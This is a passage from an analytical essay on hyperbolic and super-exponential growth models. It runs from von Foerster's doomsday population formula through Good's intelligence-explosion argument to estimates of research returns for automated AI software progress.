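The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the singularity, which gives 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 3 per cent in 1993. The actual growth rate exceeded the formula's in the 1960s, when it peaked at a little over 2 per cent, and had fallen below it by the later 1970s. But the faster growth had put the population so far ahead of the curve that the curve did not catch up until the 1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the singularity.

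Anyone who watched only the population level would have seen von Foerster's forecast confirmed for some twenty years after the growth law had failed. *Stuart Umpleby's Website* lists a 1987 article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), Cohen says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

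The immediate cause was a fall in birth rates. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level. Von Foerster's team had recommended a cut of about this size, using a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat", but birth rates fell without anyone building one.

The Week reports that critics had pointed to a different limit, the nine months it takes for a baby to develop, since a population cannot double faster than that. But the formula's doubling time does not become that short until the middle of 2025, and the formula failed when the population was still taking more than thirty years to double. That limit was therefore no use for predicting when growth would slow.

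### From more people to more ideas

Von Foerster's idea of a coalition leaves open how a larger population speeds up its own growth. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993. In his model, as Sandberg describes it, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Better technology raises output, and the population then grows until output per person returns to subsistence level.

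If output per person stays constant, population rises as a fixed power of technology, so its growth rate is a fixed multiple of technology's. Technology's growth rate is assumed to be proportional to population, so population's growth rate is too. The number of people added each year is therefore proportional to the square of the population, which gives a feedback exponent of exactly 2. Von Foerster's team had estimated 2.01 from the data.

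Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the population. He also used a test that did not depend on the shape of a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. The ranking matched this prediction, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This supports the mechanism, but a handful of regions that also differ in climate, crops and animals cannot establish a growth law.

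The model also shows that the feedback between population and technology weakened once families stopped responding to higher output by having more children. Technology could then keep improving without adding people. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, whose reply Sandberg reports, argues that the wider feedback loop survives because parents now invest more in each child, and better-educated people contribute more to technology. On this view, we can infer little from the failure of the population curve about whether technology is still accelerating. To find out, we need to look at economic output or at technology itself.

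### One hyperbola or several exponentials

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a generalised hyperbolic model to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model lets random shocks affect later growth, whereas simple curve-fitting treats each departure from the curve as an isolated error. It therefore produces a range of possible futures. Across these futures, the median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the long-run path of the economy is unstable. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts.

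The economist Robin Hanson had read much the same history differently. Using estimates of world output over two million years, he found that a few exponential "modes" fitted better than a hyperbola. Sandberg gives the doubling times in Hanson's preferred fit:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 246 times |
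| Industry | 6.3 years | About 144 times |

Within each growth mode, the economy grows at a roughly constant rate, and each change to a new mode takes less time than the economy took to double in the old one. If every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next change should come during this century. If growth then sped up about as much as it did in the previous two changes, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days.

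Two past transitions are a weak basis for predicting a third. The fitted industrial mode is also partly an extrapolation, because a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11 per cent a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Still, in Hanson's account growth should settle at a new constant rate after each jump, whereas on Roodman's hyperbola it keeps accelerating.

During a jump the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose that an economy has an old sector of size 100 growing at 1 per cent a year, and a new sector of size 1 growing at 10 per cent. Each sector is a plain exponential, but the growth rate of the whole economy rises as the new sector takes over:

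| Year | Growth rate of the whole economy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 5.3 |
| 70 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.9 |

In year 50, a forecaster could fit a power law by matching the growth rate and how fast it was rising. The fit would give a feedback exponent of about 1.7 and predict a singularity in year 76. The economy actually grows by about 9 per cent that year, and by then the acceleration is almost over.

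Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* describes this bend as a "fillet", a rounded join between two straight lines on a logarithmic plot. The essay adds that super-exponential curves in financial markets usually indicate a bubble, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices up further. It predicted similar herding in AI, with investors pouring money in once the technology became effective enough. Growth in AI could then accelerate for a while because of outside money, without machines contributing to their own improvement.

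In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus avoided choosing between curves by asking what else we should observe if computing were about to make economic growth accelerate. The answer depends on how easily information and computing can substitute for ordinary inputs such as labour. If they substitute easily, capital should earn a rising share of income, computing should become a rising share of capital, and productivity should grow faster. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the AI investment of the mid-2020s, so they cannot rule out a later change.

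### Computing and information technology

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known claim of super-exponential growth in technology. In his model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the resources available for computing. He assumes that these resources grow exponentially, so knowledge follows a double exponential.

Sandberg questions why the resources in this model should grow on a fixed schedule. Advances in knowledge presumably make the economy larger, and a larger economy can spend more on computing. He argues that any such feedback would turn the double exponential into a curve with a finite-time singularity. This is slightly too strong, because if the feedback were only logarithmic, the curve would stay finite at every date. Kurzweil's preferred curve still depends on leaving out this feedback, even though his own argument makes it plausible.

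Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that a fixed sum of money could buy during the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He estimated that it doubled about every three years early in the century, every two years around the middle and every year by the end. The acceleration has not clearly continued. *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, found a doubling time of about two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Graphics processors are only one kind of chip, but a double exponential that had reached one-year doublings by 2000 should have produced even shorter ones after that.

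In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues ran statistical tests on six data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. For all six, they could reject a plain exponential but not a super-exponential curve with shrinking doubling times. This is better evidence than a single chart because it covers several technologies and tests the simpler alternative.

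The cause of the bend is still unclear. Series that begin in the nineteenth century span the change from mechanical devices to electronics, so a jump from one exponential to a faster one could have caused some of it. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée proposed in 1975 that technologies such as power generation and typesetting followed hyperbolic trends made up of many smaller S-curves. Under either explanation, the overall trend depends on new technologies continuing to arrive. Nagy and colleagues asked whether the past rates of improvement were sustainable.

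The shape of the curve also depends on what is measured. According to Rescher's law, which Sandberg includes in his survey, the number of first-rate scientific findings rises only with the logarithm of total investment. If investment grows exponentially, first-rate findings accumulate linearly, while second-rate findings and the machines used to produce them multiply much faster.

### The selection of milestones and data

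Some attempts to measure acceleration use lists of milestones instead of a measured quantity. A dispute between Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis shows the weakness of this approach most clearly. Modis collected turning points in the history of life and technology from several sources and estimated how much each increased complexity. A large S-curve fit the data best, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major change doubles every decade. In reply, Modis objected to Kurzweil's method and disputed that the data were independent.

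Kurzweil answered the charge of hand-picking by combining fifteen lists by different authors and institutions. This guards against one person's bias, but not against a bias that all the authors share. Sandberg notes that we know more about recent events and find them more dramatic. If people remember one great event from the past ten years, one from the ninety years before that and one from the preceding nine hundred, the gaps between events on their list will shrink towards the present whatever the true pace of change.

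One possible check is whether the predicted date depends on when someone compiled the list of milestones. Memory bias would make milestones cluster near the compiler's own time, so a list from 1800 would converge on about 1800. A real hyperbola would give the same later date whenever the list was compiled. Von Foerster's formula did fairly well on this test, at least by his team's own calculation, but researchers have rarely applied it to milestone charts.

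Small samples add to the problem. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins used five data points to derive an equation for human "mindsteps" that converges on 2053. Others have used different events and obtained different results. Robert Aunger found that the gaps between major transitions had shrunk over the long run but levelled off during the past century, which he thought would preclude a singularity. Sandberg warns that researchers who already believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one.

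Population data leave less room for such choices, but they are still uncertain. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people in the year 0, whereas later estimates mostly lie between 170 and 300 million. Errors of that size matter because a fit over two thousand years depends heavily on its few early points. Population is also an indirect measure of technology, as the decades since 1960 have shown.

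### A useful model with an impossible endpoint

All these hyperbolas reach infinity at a finite date, which could be a reason to reject them. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen required a plausible model of knowledge to stay finite at every future date and to vanish only in the infinite past. Under the power law, a feedback exponent above 1 breaks the first condition and an exponent below 1 breaks the second, so only exponential growth, with an exponent of exactly 1, meets both.

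Sandberg objects that nobody should expect such an abstract model to hold forever. Ord makes the same point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by comparing hyperbolas with exponentials, which often describe the start of an S-curve very well. A hyperbola could likewise fit the early part of a process that later levels off. Ord adds that it might fit only briefly and still cover a very large range of capability, because so much of a hyperbola's growth comes near the end.

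Von Foerster's formula had a limited range at both ends. Extended backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Between the year 0 and the early 1990s, it tracked the population estimates then available more closely than its critics expected. But the population it gives rose only about 58-fold over those two thousand years, or just under six doublings. The population curve was therefore the reverse of Ord's hopeful case, because it held for a very long time but covered a small range of growth.

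The argument that a super-exponential model holds over a limited range defends it only as a description of the years in which its feedback operates. This gives no reason to trust the model's date for the singularity, which comes from extending the formula into a period when everyone expects it to fail. The formula also does not indicate when that period begins. For world population, the feedback weakened more than fifty years before the predicted singularity, and the first sign was that the growth rate stopped rising.

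## The argument that machines designing better machines steepen the curve

World population stopped accelerating once better technology no longer led to more people, and so more inventors. In the argument for an intelligence explosion, machines become the inventors. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave this argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all later machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

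This reasoning shows only that each machine could be better than the one before. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 also improves at every step, and it never reaches 2. The conclusion that progress gets ever steeper requires four premises:

1. Machines can come to do the work of designing machines.
2. A better machine does this work better or faster.
3. Enough of each gain carries over to the next machine.
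4. The cycle repeats many times before it reaches a limit.

The first two premises follow from Good's definition, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at design. Real machines may not fit that definition, so both premises still need support.

### Design ability and intelligence

A machine could match its makers' intelligence and still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers gives the example of a brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce a person's behaviour. Improving the emulation gives a more faithful copy of the same mind, but not a cleverer one. The first premise therefore depends on whether human-level AI comes from what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, but the learning algorithms that produce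 today's leading AI systems seem to be.

The loop could also start before Good's ultraintelligent machine exists. Chalmers notes that a system well below human level could start it, provided the system could improve itself or design a better successor.

The second premise assumes that more intelligent systems are better designers, which is not always true of people. Thorstad (*Against the singularity hypothesis*) points out that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing an intelligent machine. Chalmers avoids this problem by leaving intelligence out. The loop requires only some capacity, which he calls G, that helps a system create successors with more of it. Programming ability is a plausible example. The argument then has to link G to whatever else people care about, such as the ability to do science.

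This version is easier to defend, but its conclusion is narrower. Programming ability could explode while scientific or political judgement lagged behind, so a growth curve for G would not describe technology in general.

### How much of each gain carries over

Chalmers calls his version of the third premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks opponents have their best chance of resisting the argument at this premise.

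Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more capable than its designers. The table sets the designers' capability at 1 and shows what happens if later gains shrink, stay the same or grow.

| Gain in successive generations (per cent) | Capability after 20 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5, ... | 1.2 | Never | Levels off at 1.2 |
| 10, 9.9, 9.8, ... | 5.7 | 65 | Levels off at about 17,000 |
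| 10, 10, 10, ... | 6.7 | 49 | Exponential |
| 10, 11, 12.1, ... | 134 | 20 | Super-exponential |

The first row is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. In the second, each gain is 1 per cent smaller than the last, yet capability still rises about 17,000-fold. Chalmers makes a similar allowance when he says that the proportionality thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, but in this row it fails in every generation. Machines could therefore become vastly more capable along a curve that bends down on a logarithmic plot.

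Exact proportionality, in the third row, gives only exponential growth if every generation takes equally long, because the growth rate is then constant. The rate rises only if the percentage gains increase or the generations get shorter. Factorial growth would need gains of 100 per cent, then 200, then 300, and neither Good nor Chalmers gives a reason to expect that pattern.

Chalmers thinks the gains might increase, because machines that are 10 per cent more capable might make breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he suggests that Turing was only a relatively small amount better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made.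 Sceptics can accept that gains were more than proportionate then and still doubt that they would remain so over many cycles. Thorstad adds that Turing's work is itself a reason to think the difference in design ability was large. Both objections seem right insofar as one example can't establish the thesis, but they don't refute it.

Whether gains are proportionate also depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaling of it, such as the logarithm. Gains of 10 per cent per generation become equal additions on a logarithmic scale, which are ever smaller percentages of a growing total. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, but people can still dispute how much smarter one machine is than another.

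### Solomonoff's four years

Faster machines could drive the loop even if they were no smarter. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed such a model in 1985, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* presents a simplified version. Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people do the research. Then suppose AI researchers take over and run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on.

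| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards | Time left before year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 | 1 year |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 | 6 months |
| 10th | 34 hours | 1,024 | 34 hours |
| 20th | 2 minutes | About 1 million | 2 minutes |

The times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... add up to 4, so computing speed goes to infinity after four years. The speeds in the table lie on the hyperbola 4/(4 − t), with t in years, which has a feedback exponent of 2. Under human researchers, the slope was already proportional to the speed of computers, as in any exponential. The AI researchers' pace is proportional to that speed as well, which makes the slope proportional to its square. (If they could move to faster hardware continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the singularity would come after about 2.9 years.)

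The twentieth doubling requires designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of computers in two minutes. Any minimum time for that cycle, however short, would remove the singularity.

In Chalmers's model combining speed and intelligence, each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and twice as fast. Both quantities go to infinity after four years. A day before the singularity, the machines are about a thousand times as fast as the first generation but only 2.6 times as intelligent. They reach 100 times the first generation's intelligence only in the last millionth of a second. Nearly all the growth in intelligence therefore comes from cycles that are far too short to be possible.

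The model in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also includes a budget. Sandberg writes it as two equations:

dC/dt = Rx

growth rate of x = AC

C is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and starts at 1. R is the money spent on AI each year, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and A is a constant. According to the second equation, a community twice as large improves computers twice as fast.

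Suppose the original human community doubles the computing power per dollar every four years. If R is 1, one year's budget could buy the equivalent of that whole community at the starting price, and C goes to infinity in about 4.5 years. This takes about 11 years with a tenth of the budget and about 21 with a hundredth, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long. Any positive budget eventually leads to a singularity, but this result depends heavily on the second equation, in which computers never become harder to improve.

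### Moravec's threshold for the speed-up

In work from 1999 and 2003 that Ord summarises, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that the argument does not require speed to double with every generation. In the table below, the first generation of machines takes two years to produce its successor, and each later generation takes two years divided by its speed.

| Speed of the nth generation | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 generations | Time for all generations |
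|---|---|---|---|
| n | 5.9 years | 15.0 years | No limit |
| n^2 | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 2^(n − 1) | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| n! | 3.4 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |

In the first row, each generation adds one unit of speed, and the waits of 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on add up without limit. Each wait is inversely proportional to the current speed, so speed grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth.

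A quadratic speed-up is enough for a singularity. The exact threshold lies between the first two rows, at n log n log log n and so on, where each factor is the logarithm of the one before. Speeds that grow like n log n fall just short and produce roughly a double exponential over time, like the borderline rule A ln A in the equations for continuous growth.

The last row shows that whether there is a singularity depends on what the horizontal axis counts. Speed grows factorially with each generation, so it is finite in every generation. But all the generations fit into about 3.4 years, so the same machines' speed has a singularity when plotted against time. A claim that progress will be factorial is therefore incomplete without the length of each step.

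Moravec also modelled a period in which people and machines both contribute. In the version Sandberg describes, each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computing speed by a fixed factor. People add knowledge at a constant rate, which on its own gives the regular doublings of Moore's law, while machines add it in proportion to their speed.

Suppose that people alone would double computing speed every two years. Ten years before the singularity, the growth rate is only about 3 per cent higher than it would be without the machines' help, so a forecaster would see an almost perfect exponential. The rate is a third higher four years before the singularity, and twice as high two years before. Moravec thought that the assumed link between knowledge and speed was far too optimistic, but he found that several weaker links also produce a singularity.

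### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad's objections mostly concern growth. He takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or hyperbolically until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He argues that bare possibility is not enough to support such an extraordinary claim, because fast growth usually slows down. His reasons include bottlenecks and physical limits, which bear on the fourth premise, and two others that bear on the third.

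The first objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Better researchers may catch more, but the remaining fish are still harder to catch, so AI researchers would face the same problem. For example, Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose about eighteenfold.

Thorstad uses this figure against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that intelligence could grow hyperbolically. Bostrom supposed that a roughly constant research effort had doubled the capacity of computing systems every 18 months. If so, the improvement produced by the same effort must have grown in proportion to capacity. Once machines supplied the effort, the effort would also grow in proportion to capacity, and the feedback exponent would be 2, as in Solomonoff's model. Thorstad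 replies that the research effort was not constant, so the improvement from a given effort did not grow in proportion to capacity.

This correction is small, at least for hardware. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they grew about three-million-fold, far more than the eighteenfold rise in research effort. If machines supplied research effort in proportion to computing capacity, these figures would lower the exponent from 2 to about 1.8. That still gives a singularity, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't by itself rule out accelerating growth.

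Thorstad's other reason matters more, because it means that capacity may not grow in proportion to effort. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling. Transistor counts in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in hardware.

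Ord's discussion of measurement weakens part of this evidence. Researchers rate chess and Go programs on the Elo scale, which is a logarithm of playing strength. When a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so we could describe the same progress as linear or exponential. This does not weaken the findings on weather or oil. It also leaves open which scale is relevant to the loop, since neither an Elo rating nor the odds of winning measures how much better a system is at designing its successor.

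The objection is also weaker against Solomonoff's model, which doesn't assume that faster computers are smarter. An AI researcher on a computer twice as fast does twice as much thinking in a day, even if its intelligence stays the same. A separate objection is that twice as much thinking may produce less than twice as much progress, particularly when experiments take time.

Thorstad's critics also questioned which claim he was arguing against. Several researchers replied to Harris's (2024) *Summary* of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI argued that Thorstad had conflated a sudden takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic. Sevilla added that standard economic models predict hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and that people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered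 that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, only one reason to demand a strong argument, and that he had found the leading philosophical arguments too weak. He also considered economic growth a separate subject.

The last answer is only partly convincing. A forecast of economic growth does not show that machines will become vastly more intelligent than people. But the models Sevilla cites contain the feedback loop that the curve model requires, in which AI labour improves technology and better technology produces more AI labour.

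### Why civilisation has not exploded already

People have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and computers have helped to design computers for decades. An objector could say that this process is already self-improving, yet has produced fairly steady growth in recent times and no explosion. So machines' help in making better machines cannot be enough on its own to steepen the curve.

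This is a good objection to the argument if its first premise is not fully met. People who use better tools remain part of the process, and the tools don't make them faster or more numerous. Moravec's mixed model behaves the same way at first. Ten years before its singularity, the machines contribute only about a thirtieth as much as people do, and growth is almost exactly exponential. On this view, civilisation has been in the early, nearly exponential part of the curve. But growth would have looked the same if machines were never going to take over the rest of the work, so we cannot tell from past growth which is true.

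Civilisation has not always grown steadily, either. In the discussion of Harris's summary, Sevilla wrote that growth had accelerated for most of human history. Thorstad called this deeply misleading, because societies had moved from slower to faster growth modes but growth had not accelerated within each mode. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a long series of such moves sounds very much like acceleration. Roodman's hyperbola and Hanson's series of exponentials differ on the same point, and the historical data are too poor to settle it.

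On either reading, growth rates rose over the long run. If Kremer's feedback loop between population and ideas caused the rise, AI could revive the loop, since a company with more money can run more copies of a trained system without waiting for a new generation to grow up. The history of civilisation therefore gives some support to the argument, but only if AI systems can replace researchers, not just assist them. It also shows that such a loop can run for thousands of years with growth far slower than in Solomonoff's model.

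### Three conclusions of different strength

In the same exchange, Thorstad distinguished accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. Good's argument could support either, or a finite-time singularity, depending on how strong its premises are. All three conclusions depend on the second premise, that better machines do the design work better or faster. The table shows what each requires of the other premises.

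| Conclusion | Premise 1: machines do the design work | Premise 3: gains carry over | Premise 4: the cycle repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | Some of it | Not required | Not required |
| Continually rising growth rate | All or nearly all of it | Each cycle brings a larger percentage gain, or a similar gain in less time | For as long as the rise lasts |
| Finite-time singularity | All of it | Capability grows without limit while cycle times shrink towards zero fast enough | Infinitely often |

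A one-off speed-up requires the fewest assumptions. If AI systems doubled the output of human researchers and then stopped improving, progress would be faster than before, even without a self-improvement loop. A loop in which every cycle takes the same time and improves the machines by the same proportion gives the same kind of result, because it replaces one exponential with another.

Such a speed-up could still transform the world. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also took part in the discussion, suggested using the word "singularity" for a more than tenfold rise in the size of the economy within a decade. That takes steady growth of about 26 per cent a year, so someone could accept all of Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration and still expect a singularity in this sense.

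A singularity in the mathematical sense requires conditions that nobody can meet in practice. Chalmers accepts that physical laws limit speed and intelligence, and argues only that machines might approach those limits, which he thinks are far above the human level. He would find it surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest possible intelligence. He thinks the cycle is more likely to end because people or machines choose not to continue it.

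The curve model needs the growth rate to keep rising, but the general argument leaves this conclusion most open. Good's reasoning makes it plausible that better machines would help to build better ones. Whether growth then accelerates depends on whether the machines' extra research outweighs the increasing difficulty of the next improvement.

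## How strong the returns to research must be for growth to accelerate

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model in which more research speeds up progress and harder problems slow it down. He wanted to explain why growth in rich countries had not accelerated even though their number of researchers had risen for decades. Most current estimates of whether AI could speed up its own progress start from his equation.

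### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

The equation gives the slope of technology, A, in terms of the number of researchers, L, and the level that technology has already reached:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

The constant δ sets the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 52 per cent if λ is 0.6. The exponent β makes ideas harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts a given team's growth rate by 29 per cent.

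If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. (At β = 0.5, it eventually grows with the square of time.) A steady growth rate requires more and more researchers, since L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of the number of researchers then supports λ/β doublings of technology, and this ratio is r, the returns to research.

Strictly, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. When the staff grows at a steady rate, that total doubles as often as the staff does, so r can also be measured per doubling of staff. Ho and Whitfill (2025) give a simple example in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r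 is 2.

### When the researchers run on software

When economists apply the equation to AI, they usually let A stand for software efficiency, the inverse of the computing power (compute) needed to reach a given level of ability. One measure, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), is the training time needed to predict text as well as the early language model GPT-2. That time fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 a year.

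Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism, better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces still better AI. The simplest way to write this down is to say that the number of AI researchers equals the available compute, C, multiplied by software efficiency:

L = C A

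Doubling the efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. (This treats efficiency in training a model and efficiency in running it as the same thing, although an advance in one need not help the other.) Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C is fixed, this is the power law with feedback exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the problems are harder. Growth accelerates exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r exceeds 1.

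Papers define r differently. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, r is the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which is p here. Both versions of r have their threshold at 1, but they differ everywhere else. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and the feedback exponent is 1.1.

Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find. In the model, he is right whenever β is above zero, but growth can still accelerate if β is smaller than λ. To judge whether his objection rules out acceleration, we need to know how quickly ideas get harder to find relative to how much an extra researcher contributes.

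Ord points out that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion", since it produces ever more researchers of the same intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Cunningham and colleagues warn, however, that software efficiency could accelerate without an equal acceleration in broad abilities. AI might become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, but remain much less useful in work where good data are scarce. An r above 1 would then accelerate software efficiency while leaving economic growth largely unchanged.

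### One case on each side of the threshold

In a power law, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, and here that factor equals 2^(β − λ). The table keeps λ at 0.6 and changes only β. Times are multiples of the first doubling time in each column.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| p | 1.1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Second doubling | 0.93 | 1 | 1.11 |
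| Tenth doubling | 0.54 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First 10 doublings together | 7.5 | 10 | 16.7 |
| First 20 doublings together | 11.2 | 20 | 64 |
| All doublings together | 15 | No limit | No limit |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the singularity comes after about seven and a half years, and the first thousandfold gain takes half of that time. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the last, and the curve flattens on a logarithmic plot.

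The pace depends on the values of λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 97 per cent as long as the one before, and the time to the singularity would be about 29 times the length of the first doubling.

Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year and the workforce then jumps a hundredfold. With λ at 0.6, the growth rate immediately rises about sixteenfold (100^0.6). The table shows how long the next thousandfold gain takes if compute for experiments does not limit the researchers.

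| | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| Human researchers, old pace | 6.3 years |
| Hundredfold jump, r = 0.8 | 8.4 months |
| Hundredfold jump, r = 1.2 | 3.4 months |

With r at 0.8, growth slows from the day the workforce jumps, but it stays above the old rate until software is about 100 million times as efficient. That takes almost six years, compared with 17 at the old pace. For the first thousandfold gain, the jump in the workforce matters much more than whether r is above or below 1. Showing that r is below 1 would rule out a growth rate that keeps rising on its own, but not a very large one-off speed-up.

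### Reading r from past growth

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, r, can be calculated from the growth rates of technology and research effort. Technology's growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), stays steady only when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. When growth is steady, r is therefore technology's growth rate divided by that of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this calculation as the conventional way to predict an explosion. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the inputs used to improve it, returns are strong enough for growth to accelerate once better algorithms supply those inputs.

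*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, made this kind of comparison between research effort and progress across whole fields, such as computer chips, crop yields and medicine. In field after field, they found that the same progress required more and more researchers, though the size of the effect varied widely. Assuming that λ is 1, they estimated β at about 0.2 for Moore's law and about 3 for the American economy as a whole, which makes r about 5 for Moore's law and about a third for the economy.

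The chip figure is easy to check. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in research effort, which is a little over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled more than 21 times over the same period. That makes r about 5, even in an industry that people often cite as proof that ideas are getting harder to find. But the figure of a third for the whole American economy would rule out acceleration, so AI researchers cannot just borrow a value of r from elsewhere.

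For software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared estimation methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), from dividing one growth rate by another to more elaborate statistical fits. In one case study, they estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Chess has unusually good records of both effort and progress, but a chess program is a small, mature piece of software, and there is no particular reason to expect the same returns from research on language models.

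Eth and Davidson came to the opposite conclusion. They combined evidence on the rate of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. They therefore expect full automation of AI research to start an accelerating loop, even without new chips.

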